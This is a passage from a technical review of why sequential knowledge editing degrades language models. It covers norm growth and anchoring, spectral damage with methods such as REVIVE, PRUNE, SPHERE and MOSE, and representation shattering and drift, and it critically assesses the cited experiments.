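Liu and colleagues try to break the feedback loop by fixing the length of the target value. Their method, Norm-Anchor Scaling, lets the editor find a target v̂ as usual and then rescales it before changing the weights:

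v_new = τ v̂/‖v̂‖.

The anchor τ is the root-mean-square length of target values in the unedited model. Estimating it from 1,000 trial edits gives about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-J. The direction of the target stays the same.

With ‖v_new‖² fixed at τ², the recursion becomes

average ‖Wₙ‖² ≈ (1 − K s_old)‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + K(τ² − b_old).

In the experiments, K s_old lay between 0 and 1, so the factor multiplying ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² is now less than 1 and the squared norm levels off at (τ² − b_old)/s_old. At that point, the values the matrix already returns are on average as long as the anchor, so an edit is about as likely to shorten a value as to lengthen it. The bound relies on the fitted patterns and doesn't guarantee that the norm levels off near its original size, but in the experiments the norm stayed much closer to that size than without anchoring.

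Liu and colleagues measured how long an editor stays usable by applying CounterFact edits one at a time and recording the first checkpoint at which the harmonic mean of success, generalization and locality was 60 or lower.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B: edits before collapse, without → with anchoring | GPT-J: edits before collapse, without → with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 3,200 |
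| PRUNE | 400 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 → 1,400 | 2,800 → 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 → no collapse in 20,877 | 17,000 → no collapse in 20,877 |

They report that the usable horizon on Llama-3-8B became more than four times as long, averaged across the four editors. On GPT-J the gains were smaller, from 1.2 to 2 times, although the AlphaEdit figure is a minimum because the edits ran out before the model collapsed. Anchoring also improved ENCORE's long-run performance on real-world facts, raising success after 32,541 edits from 4.8% to 76.8%.

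Anchoring seems to help over a long run by stopping targets from growing, not by making each edit weaker from the start. To check whether it weakens individual edits, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits, each to a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B. MEMIT's success was 98.2% with and without anchoring, and generalization rose slightly with anchoring, from 80.3% to 82.1%. Among the quarter of edits that anchoring shortened most, success fell only from 100% to 99.2%.

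The exact anchor matters little. When Liu and colleagues deliberately set τ too low or too high, from 4.6 to 6.0, the overall score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0 and 83.9. Anchoring also made the results depend less on the order of the edits. AlphaEdit's gap between edit orders after 1,500 edits shrank from 28 points to under 3.

AlphaEdit with anchoring kept Llama-3-8B's edit success at 98.0 over the whole CounterFact stream, compared with 66.3 without anchoring. The model also retained most of its general ability on GLUE tasks, though its scores on MRPC, a test of paraphrase detection, declined noticeably. The gain in edit success was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, from 84.6 to 90.4, and generalization fell from 58.4 to 55.1.

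### Edits that cannot change the norm

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSE, a method that eliminates norm growth by multiplying the matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q instead of adding an update, so that W′ = QW. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Since QᵀQ = I, the squared norm of QW is the trace of WᵀQᵀQW, which is the squared norm of W. MOSE chooses the Q that best fits the new values while changing the old ones as little as possible, a standard problem that a singular value decomposition solves exactly.

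MOSE multiplies the weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix Q, which severely restricts its edits. QWk always has the same length as Wk, so an edit can change a value's direction but not its length. Even so, after 4,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE scored 98.9 for edit success, 98.6 for generalization and 89.7 for locality, compared with 90.2, 82.6 and 78.3 for AlphaEdit. If these results hold up, editors can store thousands of facts without increasing the matrix's norm.

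The results don't show that MOSE works because the norm stays fixed. MOSE also chooses a layer for each fact and edits that layer and its two neighbors. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, the version that always edited the same layer did worst. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix also preserves the ratio between the edited matrix's largest and smallest singular values, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of that ratio.

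A constant norm doesn't guarantee that the model still performs well. Xu and colleagues multiplied the matrix by random orthogonal matrices to show that its norm stayed the same. But a random rotation would also turn each fact's value in a random direction, so the layer would no longer return the right value for any fact.

### Cause or symptom?

Norm growth might only be a sign that an editor is making many large, badly aimed changes. Anand's noise controls partly support this view. Random noise with the same norm as a moderate edit barely affected MMLU, though noise with the same norm as an exploding LoRA update destroyed the model. An extremely large change can therefore ruin a model through size alone, but size alone can't explain the damage from ordinary edits.

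Models also do not all fail at the same norm. AlphaEdit only doubled the norm of Llama-3-8B's edited matrices over 10,000 edits, yet Suresh and Hariharan found that the model's general ability had largely collapsed by then. With anchoring, MEMIT still collapsed after 1,500 edits, even though the norm no longer exploded. In the AlphaEdit run that anchoring kept from collapsing, Llama-3-8B's locality still fell from 89.8 to 60.4, so much of the damage to neighboring facts evidently occurs even when the norm is controlled.

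The norm constraint also fails to help some editors. With EMMET on Llama-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues found that the setting with the best editing scores (λₙ = 20) lowered locality from 58.1 to 54.4 and made general ability worse. A stronger setting (λₙ = 100) also lowered edit success from 93.9 to 90.4 and left general ability about the same as without the constraint. They also report only limited benefit for AlphaEdit, which already penalizes the size of its updates but still lets the matrix norm grow. They leave the theoretical reasons open.

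The formula suggests that a penalty can change the direction of EMMET's update but can't shrink the shift in an edited key's output, because EMMET requires each edited key to return its full target value. In the example with the key (1, 1), setting λₙ to 1 made MEMIT's update a third smaller. Under EMMET's requirement, the same penalty makes the update only 1% smaller and raises the leak to the common key from 1.0% to 1.9%. The penalty may therefore help MEMIT largely by making each edit stop further short of its target.

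Norm-Anchor Scaling is the best evidence that growth contributes to the decline, because it changes only the length of the target and has almost no effect on single edits. As with early stopping, though, the benefit could come from either the smaller matrix or weaker interference, because shorter targets usually mean shorter value shifts.

Two tests could separate these effects. One would multiply the second feed-forward matrices in layers 4 to 8 of an unedited model by two, and then by ten, and measure its general ability. Any loss would come from the enlarged layers alone. The other would edit a model as usual but scale each edited matrix back to its original norm after every batch. If the model still declined at the same rate, the direction of the accumulated changes would matter more than their size. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report these tests.

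## Damage to the main directions of the weight matrix

A matrix can keep its size and still stop working properly if edits change the directions along which it acts most strongly. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Chi Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a key mechanism behind the collapse of edited models. Their analysis relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

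W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of a key along one input direction vᵢ, multiplies it by a strength σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along one output direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. Their squares add up to the squared norm of the matrix, so the norm measures the parts' total strength but not their directions.

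Zhang and colleagues call the sum of a matrix's singular values its energy. They count the strongest parts of the matrix as dominant, up to a given share of that energy. A feed-forward matrix in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 singular values. Because the largest are counted first, at most 410 are needed to reach 10% of the energy.

### Three experiments on Llama-3-8B

The first experiment kept only the strongest directions of the feed-forward matrices. With the top 5% by energy, at most 205 directions, the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability is concentrated in the dominant directions. The 62.6% figure is hard to interpret without the model's score with the same matrices set to zero, because its other modules would still work and guessing alone earns some points.

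The second experiment divided the parts into ten groups of equal energy and added random noise of a fixed norm to one group at a time. The noise sent the group's input directions to random outputs. Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the bottom three had little or no effect.

Noise of equal norm can change the outputs more in the dominant input directions if ordinary keys lie mostly along them. The result might then only reflect which directions ordinary text uses, which editors already estimate with the second-moment matrix C. But Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that avoids this problem by restricting the noise to one group of output directions and spreading it evenly over the input directions, so the expected size of the change in the output was the same for every group. Noise in the dominant directions was again the most harmful, which is good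 evidence that direction matters as well as size. However, the noise was still more concentrated in the top groups because they contain fewer directions.

The third experiment followed the dominant directions through 2,000 CounterFact edits, which MEMIT made in 20 rounds of 100. It used two measures. Subspace similarity compares the dominant parts as a whole:

LSₜ = ⟨Ŵₜ, Ŵ₀⟩ / (‖Ŵₜ‖ ‖Ŵ₀‖).

Ŵ₀ is the original matrix rebuilt from the top 10% of its parts by energy, and Ŵₜ is the same for the matrix after round t. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, so LS is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each treated as one long vector. Singular vector similarity compares single directions:

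SSₜʲ = vₜ · vⱼ,

where vₜ is a dominant input direction of the edited matrix and vⱼ is one of the original input directions. A value of 1 means that the two coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

Edit success and GLUE scores were stable in the early rounds, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, the dominant input directions gradually turned until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones, and the output directions followed the same trend. The change took longer with AlphaEdit, where the highest similarity to any original direction fell steadily over 10,000 edits and ended below 0.3.

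The timing only partly supports a causal explanation. Performance started to fall around round 10, but subspace similarity didn't drop sharply until about round 15, some 500 edits later. Single directions began to turn earlier, but they are a less reliable measure. When two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change in the matrix can turn both directions far. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 2.01 and 2.00 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.01 to both zeros changes the matrix by only 0.5% of its norm but turns its singular directions by 32 degrees.

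### REVIVE: removing the part of an update that touches the dominant directions

If damage to the dominant directions causes the collapse, protecting them should prevent it. REVIVE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, takes an update ΔW from any editor and writes it in terms of the matrix's singular directions:

ΔW = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ.

The coefficient αᵢⱼ is the strength with which the update connects input direction j to output direction i. REVIVE finds the smallest k for which the top k singular values make up a chosen share τ of the energy, normally 10%. It then sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever i or j is k or less, and applies what remains:

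ΔW_safe = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ),

where the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the protected output and input directions. If W is a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1, and REVIVE protects only the first direction, it deletes the first row and first column of the update and keeps the other four entries.

The table shows success, generalization and locality on CounterFact for Llama-3-8B, edited in batches of 100. The NSE editor changes only the neurons it selects as most relevant to a fact. The unedited model's locality is 89.7.

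| Editor | 10,000 edits, without REVIVE | 10,000 edits, with REVIVE | 20,000 edits, with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.3 / 55.0 / 48.1 | 95.6 / 84.6 / 62.2 | 91.9 / 79.7 / 56.9 |
| RECT | 60.2 / 54.9 / 50.6 | 92.7 / 80.0 / 63.1 | 89.0 / 76.8 / 60.5 |
| NSE | 77.6 / 44.4 / 86.1 | 98.9 / 92.3 / 65.7 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 61.8 |

REVIVE improved general ability just as much. Without it, GLUE scores fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT or RECT, and AlphaEdit's scores had collapsed after 8,000. With REVIVE, the edited models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after 10,000 edits. REVIVE also helped MEND, which doesn't use a closed-form formula. On ZsRE, MEND's edit success in GPT-J was 2.4% after 50 single edits, but with REVIVE it was 81.2% after 1,000.

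Locality is REVIVE's weak point. Adding REVIVE to NSE lowered locality by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to plain NSE's failed edits, which inflate its locality score by leaving neighboring facts unchanged. But locality was far below the unedited model's score with every editor, and it kept falling between 10,000 and 20,000 edits. In the 3,000-edit comparison with DeltaEdit, REVIVE raised AlphaEdit's generalization by nearly nine points but left its locality unchanged. We would expect this if damage to neighboring facts came mainly from overlapping keys, because REVIVE doesn't specifically reduce that overlap.

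Protecting more directions improves locality but makes edits generalize less well. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, raising τ from 10% to 30% increased locality from 62.2 to 71.9 after 10,000 edits, while generalization fell from 84.6 to 67.6.

REVIVE also limits the growth of the matrix's norm, so its success doesn't prove that damage to the original directions causes the collapse. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 105.5 to 20,947, but only to 163.5 with REVIVE. Yet at the 10% setting, REVIVE deletes at most about 12% of the coefficients αᵢⱼ in a matrix of this shape. The growth must therefore depend heavily on those coefficients, either because the updates are concentrated in them or because their growth makes later updates larger.

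The way REVIVE chooses its directions also makes the result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe it as protecting the directions of the original weights, but their implementation recalculates the decomposition from the current weights before each update. If edits create a strong new direction, REVIVE will start to protect it too, and later edits can't add to that direction. This would limit growth in any direction, whether or not it came from pretraining. Comparing this version with one that always protects the original directions would show how much the difference matters.

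### An earlier explanation: the condition number

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, had already used singular values to explain the decline, but without considering directions. They focused on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest:

κ = σ_max / σ_min.

Their argument asks how far an old fact's key would have to move for the edited matrix to keep returning the same value. Matrix perturbation theory gives an upper limit on this distance. Its leading term is roughly

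‖Δk‖ / ‖k‖ ≤ κ ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖.

With a condition number of 3, an update that changes the matrix by 1% could require the key to move by up to 3%. With a condition number of 300, the limit for the same update is 300%, which rules out almost nothing. Ma and colleagues conclude that each new edit can do more damage as the condition number κ rises.

A weakness of this argument is that the old keys don't move to compensate for an edit. With its key fixed, a fact's value changes by ΔWk, which depends on the update and the key but not on κ. A high condition number matters when computing a key from a value, which the model never does. The theory also gives only an upper bound, so the actual disturbance could be small even when κ is large.

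Ma and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and the condition number rose rapidly with all three. The largest singular value kept increasing while the smallest barely changed, so this rise was almost entirely due to a few directions becoming stronger. With MEMIT, the largest singular value of the summed updates was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23.4 after 100 and 935 after 200. The fortyfold increase between 100 and 200 edits suggests that the later updates were much larger, which fits the feedback account of norm growth.

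Their remedy, PRUNE, decomposes the sum of all updates and shrinks any singular value σ̂ that exceeds the original matrix's largest, σ_max:

F(σ̂) = σ_max + log_α(σ̂) − log_α(σ_max).

The base α sets the strength of the restraint. For example, if σ_max is 10 and α is 2, a singular value of 80 becomes 13. PRUNE then adds the restrained updates to the original matrix. In the main experiments, it does this only once, after all the edits.

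PRUNE worked well over short runs. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B scored close to zero on four general tasks, but with PRUNE it scored about as well as before editing. PRUNE helped MEND much less, with serious decline beginning after about 20 edits instead of 10. Over longer runs, limiting the singular values was not enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B gave none of its edited ZsRE answers after 10,000 edits with PRUNE, and adding REVIVE raised edit success to 56.6%. Either the direction of an update matters as well as its strength, or REVIVE is better at keeping the matrix small.

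### Rows that bunch together

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, look at the rows of the matrix instead. Each row holds the weights that produce one entry of the output, and they call it a neuron. If every row is rescaled to length one, the rows become points on a sphere, or on a hypersphere when there are more than three dimensions. Hyperspherical energy measures how closely these points bunch together:

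HE = Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖⁻ˢ,

where ŵᵢ is the i-th row after rescaling and s is a positive number. Pairs of rows that point in nearly the same direction are close together and add a large amount to the sum, so a low energy means that the rows are well spread out. This quantity is unrelated to the sum of singular values that REVIVE uses.

Edits can make rows bunch together because each ROME edit adds a multiple of a single vector, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, to every row. A large enough update pulls many rows toward the line along that vector, some in one direction and some in the opposite direction.

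Liu and colleagues made 5,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with each of six editors, in batches of 100. Hyperspherical energy was strongly correlated with editing performance, and drops in performance coincided with rapid changes in energy. AlphaEdit kept the rows most evenly spread and maintained its performance longest. Between consecutive batches, larger changes in energy went with larger changes in edit success and generalization. This is better evidence than a correlation over a whole run, but a single large update could still cause both changes.

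They also prove a theorem that links energy to lost knowledge:

ΔV ≥ (ΔHE / K)²,

where ΔV is the total squared change in the matrix's outputs and K depends on the original weights. A large change in energy therefore guarantees a large change in outputs. However, the proof assumes that the keys are perpendicular vectors of length one that cover every input direction equally. Under that assumption, ΔV is exactly ‖ΔW‖², the squared norm of the update. The theorem then says only that the energy can't change much unless the update is large. It contains no information about which facts the update disturbs. The proof also assumes small updates and measures distances between rows without first rescaling them to length one, so in the theorem even doubling every weight would change the energy.

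SPHERE, the remedy, weakens the part of each update that lies along the matrix's principal input directions:

ΔW′ = ΔW (I − αVₖVₖᵀ).

The columns of Vₖ are the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW, which are also the dominant input directions in a singular value decomposition of W. SPHERE is therefore close to a one-sided, softer version of REVIVE. It leaves the output directions unprotected and, when combined with AlphaEdit, only halves the update's component along each principal input direction (α = 0.5). It also covers more directions, enough to account for half the sum of the squared singular values. Because the two methods are so similar despite explaining the damage differently, SPHERE's results can't show that its improvement comes from spreading out the rows.

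Liu and colleagues used SPHERE with AlphaEdit for 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The CounterFact scores below use the stricter, top-prediction measure.

| Model | CounterFact: success / generalization / locality | ZsRE: success / generalization / locality |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5 / 0.4 / 18.1 | 35.4 / 34.2 / 38.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 4.4 / 1.7 / 0.6 | 86.6 / 81.3 / 28.8 |
| AlphaEdit with SPHERE | 52.9 / 32.1 / 5.0 | 90.0 / 84.7 / 45.4 |

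The model edited with SPHERE kept its original performance on four tests of general ability, including mathematics and reading questions, through 15,000 edits. But its locality on CounterFact was less than a third of the unedited model's, so the edits still disturbed neighboring facts. In an example from AlphaEdit without SPHERE, one edit changed the headquarters of Irish Ferries to Rome, but the model completed a sentence about the company with a long list of other cities, mostly Toronto and London. A plausible explanation is leakage from other edits whose new answers were cities.

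### Rotating the matrix instead of adding to it

Xu and colleagues blame the practice of adding updates, which raises both the norm and the condition number. With MOSE's orthogonal matrix Q, both stay the same. The Q it chooses minimizes

λ‖QWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖QWK₁ − V₁‖²,

where K₀ holds the keys to preserve, and K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and their target values. To solve this, MOSE places the current outputs for all these keys in a matrix A and the desired outputs in a matrix B, with the columns for old keys multiplied by √λ. If the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ is UΣVᵀ, the best choice is Q = UVᵀ.

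The effect on the singular directions follows from writing out the product:

QW = Σᵢ σᵢ(Quᵢ)vᵢᵀ.

A MOSE edit leaves the singular values and input directions unchanged and rotates all the output directions together. It also preserves the angles between the values the matrix returns for different facts, so two values that are 60 degrees apart before the edit are still 60 degrees apart afterward. MOSE therefore can't move one fact's value toward another's while keeping the other fixed, and its edits are generally a compromise between old and new facts.

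Despite this restriction, MOSE also works well when it edits several facts at a time. After 500 batches of 10 CounterFact edits with MOSE, Llama-3-8B scored 94.2 for edit success, 93.6 for generalization and 88.2 for locality, compared with 82.2, 78.4 and 70.9 with AlphaEdit. Xu and colleagues report that models edited with MOSE retained 95.73% of their general ability.

MOSE complicates the claim that turning the dominant directions causes collapse, because its edits work by turning output directions. The two findings can still be consistent, since the first term of MOSE's objective penalizes changes to ordinary outputs, and Q may therefore hardly turn the dominant output directions. Measuring singular vector similarity for the output directions during a MOSE run would show whether this is the case.

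### Why all four measures can change at once

A single large rank-one addition can change the norm, the condition number, the dominant directions and the spread of the rows. For example, a matrix might have three outputs and four inputs. The first three inputs each connect to a different output, with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the fourth has no effect. An edit then adds 10 to every entry in the fourth column.

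| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3.7 | 17.7 |
| Condition number | 3 | 11 |
| Angle between the strongest input direction and the original one | 0° | 84° |
| Hyperspherical energy (s = 2) | 3 | 79 |
| Output for the key (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

The matrix scores as badly damaged on all four measures because the edit added an input direction that is stronger than the original ones. The matrix still maps those original directions exactly as before, so any key whose fourth entry is zero produces the same output.

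Real edits resemble this example in one respect, because ROME and MEMIT put most of each update in directions that ordinary keys rarely use. Zhang and colleagues find that the dominant directions after editing are nearly perpendicular to the old ones. The old directions may therefore have turned, or new directions with larger singular values may have outranked them. In the second case, the apparent turning and the growing norm reflect the same change. Ma and colleagues found a sharp rise in the largest singular value, which makes the second explanation likely for at least part of the effect.

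Real models do lose general ability, so their edits must also change the outputs for ordinary keys. To find the cause, researchers could take a model that has collapsed after 2,000 MEMIT edits and split the total change in each edited matrix into the part involving the original dominant directions and the rest. They could then add each part separately to the unedited model, first at its actual size and then with both parts scaled to the same norm. If only the first part destroyed general ability at equal norms, damage to the original directions would be a cause in its own right. If both did similar harm, the size of the change would matter more than its direction.

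A second test would rotate the input directions of the weight matrix W without increasing its norm. Multiplying W on the right by an orthogonal matrix does this, and also preserves the condition number and the angles between rows. Researchers could rotate the dominant input directions of an unedited model as far as they have rotated in an edited model when its performance starts to fall. They would also need to compare the resulting drop in performance with the drop from other changes that disturb the outputs on ordinary text by the same amount. If equal disturbances caused equal drops regardless of the type of change, all four measures would only be indirect signs of how much the edits had changed the layer's outputs.

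## Distortion of the model's representations

A change to one weight matrix affects a model's answers only through the vectors that later layers receive. Overlapping keys, oversized updates and damaged weight directions would all distort these vectors, so distortion alone doesn't favor any one of those explanations. A more specific theory starts from how models arrange representations of related things in space. In Llama-3.1-405B, for example, the representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that changing one fact can distort such an arrangement, and that this effect, which they call representation shattering, is why editing harms a model more broadly.

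### Rings in a small transformer

To test the idea, they trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on facts about 2,048 invented entities. Three random orders each arrange all the entities in a circle. Each order has eight relations, which lead to the entity one, two, three or four steps away in either direction, so there are 24 relations. The training text consists of random walks. For example, a walk might start at entity 5, go two steps clockwise in the first order, and then go three steps counterclockwise in the second.

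The trained model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the order. For some pairs of neighbors, the training text included the fact that B follows A but not that A precedes B. The model got these missing facts right about as often as the others, an ability Nishi and colleagues call logical inference. It was also 79% to 94% accurate at compositional inference, which meant following two relations in a row that it hadn't seen together. When the researchers projected the representations to three dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the correct order for each relation.

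They measure the distortion caused by an edit as

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where D holds the distance between the representations of every pair of entities before the edit, and D′ holds the same distances afterward. If three entities lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and an edit moves the last one to 3, the distances change from 1, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 3, and R is √(2/6), or 0.58. Moving every entity by the same amount leaves R at zero. Doubling every distance gives an R of 1 even though the arrangement keeps its shape, so R also picks up changes in the overall size of the representations.

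### What single edits destroyed

Nishi and colleagues made 25 false edits at each of four distances, where distance is the number of steps around the circle from the old answer to the new one. With ROME, one-step edits lowered recall by less than two points. Four-step edits lowered it by about 78 points, which left the model with roughly 19% of its facts. Logical inference fell by the same amount, and compositional inference dropped to about 6%.

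The table shows the points of recall lost in an order not involved in the edit, followed by R. The paper gives R without a unit, but the values are probably percentages. If they were plain ratios, even one-step edits, with an R of 1.8, would have changed the distances enormously while barely reducing accuracy.

| Editor | Two steps: loss / R | Three steps: loss / R | Four steps: loss / R |
|---|---|---|---|
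| ROME | 67.0 / 21.9 | 76.1 / 26.5 | 77.9 / 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 51.9 / 7.5 | 64.0 / 8.4 | 70.3 / 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 47.5 / 6.9 | 59.6 / 7.6 | 66.1 / 7.0 |
| PMET | 43.4 / 6.1 | 44.3 / 5.8 | 52.7 / 6.3 |

With every editor, most of the damage appeared between one step and two. After two steps, R tracks the loss less reliably. Under MEMIT, R fell slightly between three and four steps while the loss grew by six points. R is also less useful for comparing editors, since MEMIT's R at four steps was about a quarter of ROME's but its loss was nearly as large.

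Nishi and colleagues also used the editors to correct facts the model had learned wrongly. Correcting a single fact with ROME lowered recall in the uninvolved order by about 22 points on average, compared with 6.5 points for MEMIT, 3.8 for AlphaEdit and 2.0 for PMET. The damage from ROME's corrections varied widely, and R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

### Geometry or interference?

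In representation shattering, the model arranges entities according to how they are related, and an edit that contradicts this arrangement distorts it. The damage should grow with the distance between the old answer and the new one, so changing "December" to "November" should do less harm than changing it to "July". The theory of interference between keys has no such dependence on meaning, because an edit disturbs another fact by p times δ whatever the two facts are about.

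But interference predicts nearly the same result. If distant answers require very different values, editing toward one takes a longer shift δ, and every leak grows in proportion. In the ROME experiments, the search for a new value could run for 5 to 500 steps and stopped once the new answer ranked first, so distant answers probably received longer shifts. Comparing near and far edits with shifts of equal length would separate the two explanations.

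Some of the results are hard to explain by geometry alone. A four-step ROME edit lowered recall by 77.9 points in both the edited order and an uninvolved one. Yet the model represents each of the three orders in its own region, and because the orders are independent, a false edit in one contradicts nothing in the others. ROME's corrections of wrong facts also did far more damage than its one-step false edits, even though a correction should bring the fact into line with the ring. The damage therefore seems to depend more on how far an answer has to move than on whether the new answer fits the data.

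The small model also has few dimensions for keeping facts separate. If it follows the usual design, its keys have 96 entries, four times as many as its 24-entry token vectors. By the 1/√d estimate, two unrelated facts would typically overlap by about 0.10, ten times the figure for Llama-2-7B. That could explain why a single edit did so much damage here, when large models usually still work after hundreds.

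Nishi and colleagues treat the two explanations as compatible. They suggest that superposition packs unrelated facts into shared subspaces, so a local change to the weights also deforms the arrangements of facts the edit didn't target. On this view, the damage spreads through interference and appears in the representations as shattering.

### Months and cities in pretrained models

Nishi and colleagues tested pretrained models on the months of the year. Their prompts asked which month comes eight, nine or ten months after each of the twelve, and they used MEMIT to make the answers one, two or three months too early. For each distance, they made 36 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, in batches of four and in the same order. The further the new answers were from the true ones, the more the ring of month representations at layer 19 lost its shape, and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a revised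 version of MMLU. The ring also became more distorted with distance in Mamba 2.8B, which isn't a transformer. The researchers couldn't test Mamba on MMLU-Redux because it isn't an instruction-following model.

The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence that the choice of answers affects general ability, because it used the same prompts and the same number of edits at every distance. As with the small model, though, the value shifts may have differed in length.

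The effect was weaker for cities and countries. Nishi and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that each of 25 European cities was in a different country, once the nearest in the model's representations and once the farthest. R was on average only 1.15 times as large for the farthest country. In the two edits they illustrate, which moved Paris to Spain and to the United Kingdom, the representations of all the cities and countries collapsed inward. Such a contraction would raise R even if every place kept its position relative to the others.

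None of these experiments tested a long sequence of edits. The edits to the small model were made separately, and the longest run on a pretrained model had 36. The results support the claim that a few edits can distort the representations of other facts. Extending that claim to thousands of edits would require tracking R over a long run. Many of the facts that people want to edit also don't belong to an obvious circle or tree. Furthermore, the real-world updates that Thede and colleagues collected ruined Llama-2-7b within a few hundred edits under ROME and MEMIT. If contradicting the model's geometry were the main cause of decline, true updates like these should do much less damage than false ones.

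### Drift over hundreds of edits

In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues recorded the edited layer's representations of 1,000 factual prompts that were not among the edits, without assuming any particular geometry. After 100 MEMIT edits, the center of these representations had moved and their spread had increased, and both changes were much larger after 500 edits. Liu and colleagues suggest that later layers then receive inputs unlike any they handled in training, which could cause many kinds of failure.

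The movement of the center is a type of damage that R would not detect, because it leaves the distances between prompts unchanged. When norm anchoring limited the growth of the edited matrix, the representations stayed close to their original positions. This result doesn't show whether the drift causes the decline in performance or only accompanies the matrix's growth.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues studied how edits affect later layers. Using a million tokens of Wikipedia text, they trained a linear classifier for each pair of layers in the unedited GPT-2 XL to tell which of the two a vector came from. The classifiers were almost always right. The researchers then applied them, unchanged, to the model after 100, 500 and 2,000 ROME edits at layer 17. The classifiers began to fail in the layers right after the edited one, with vectors from one layer falling in the region that another layer's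 vectors used to occupy.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues interpret this as a change in the vectors' direction as well as their length. But the edits shortened the vectors in later layers. Vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, so the classifiers could assign a shortened vector to an earlier layer even if its direction had not changed. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before training the classifiers would show how much the vectors' direction had changed.

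*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes a similar linear boundary between representations of recalled facts before and after editing. The two groups moved back together as the researchers set more columns of the update to zero. This would happen under any theory, since setting every column to zero restores the original model.

Cao and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B's representations of 1,000 factual prompts before and after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit shifted the representations noticeably, while DeltaEdit left them largely unchanged, which Cao and colleagues consider critical to its success in preserving general ability. *MetaKE* (2026) includes a similar comparison, in which its own editor caused a smaller shift. Both papers plot the results with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbors together but doesn't preserve distances, so the plots are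 poor evidence of how far the representations moved.

### Which kinds of drift matter

For each main direction of the representations, Ren and colleagues divide the change caused by editing by the typical size of the unedited model's representations along that direction. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the relative changes at layer 30 were largest in the weakest directions. Even a single edit often changed the representations along many directions by more than their original size. Ren and colleagues argue that these distortions spread through later layers and damage reasoning.

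The measure almost guarantees part of this result. A change of 0.01 is ten times the original size in a direction where the typical size is 0.001, but only a thousandth of it where the typical size is 10. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a fragile direction isn't necessarily important. Some of the weakest directions may also be numerical artifacts, because in five of the seven layers they list, the smallest singular value is less than one forty-millionth of the largest, which is below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

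For a drift to change an answer, it has to point the right way. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the exact condition at the last step of the network, where the model turns its final vector into a score for each token. If an update moves the final vector by e, the lead of the correct token y over a competitor c changes by

(u_y − u_c) · e,

where u_y and u_c are the output weights for the two tokens. The competitor overtakes the correct token only when this change is negative and larger than the original lead. The formula assumes that the output weights stay fixed, as they do under ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

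Wu trained a 48-layer model on seven tasks in turn, changing either added LoRA matrices or a lookup table built into the model. The more the model had drifted on a task's inputs since learning that task, the more of the task it tended to forget (a rank correlation of 0.85). Drift on general mathematics and code inputs predicted forgetting poorly. Training the lookup table caused far less drift on those general inputs than LoRA did, but about as much forgetting of earlier tasks as one of the two LoRA variants. These experiments trained the model on tasks instead of editing facts, but they are a reason to measure an edited model's drift on the facts it forgets as well as on general text.

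### Key statistics that go out of date

Drift can also make the editor's calculations less accurate. Editors normally calculate the second-moment matrix C only once, from the unedited model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit several layers, and changes to earlier layers alter the keys that reach later ones, so C gradually stops matching the keys the model produces. AlphaEdit's stored keys for earlier edits can become outdated in the same way.

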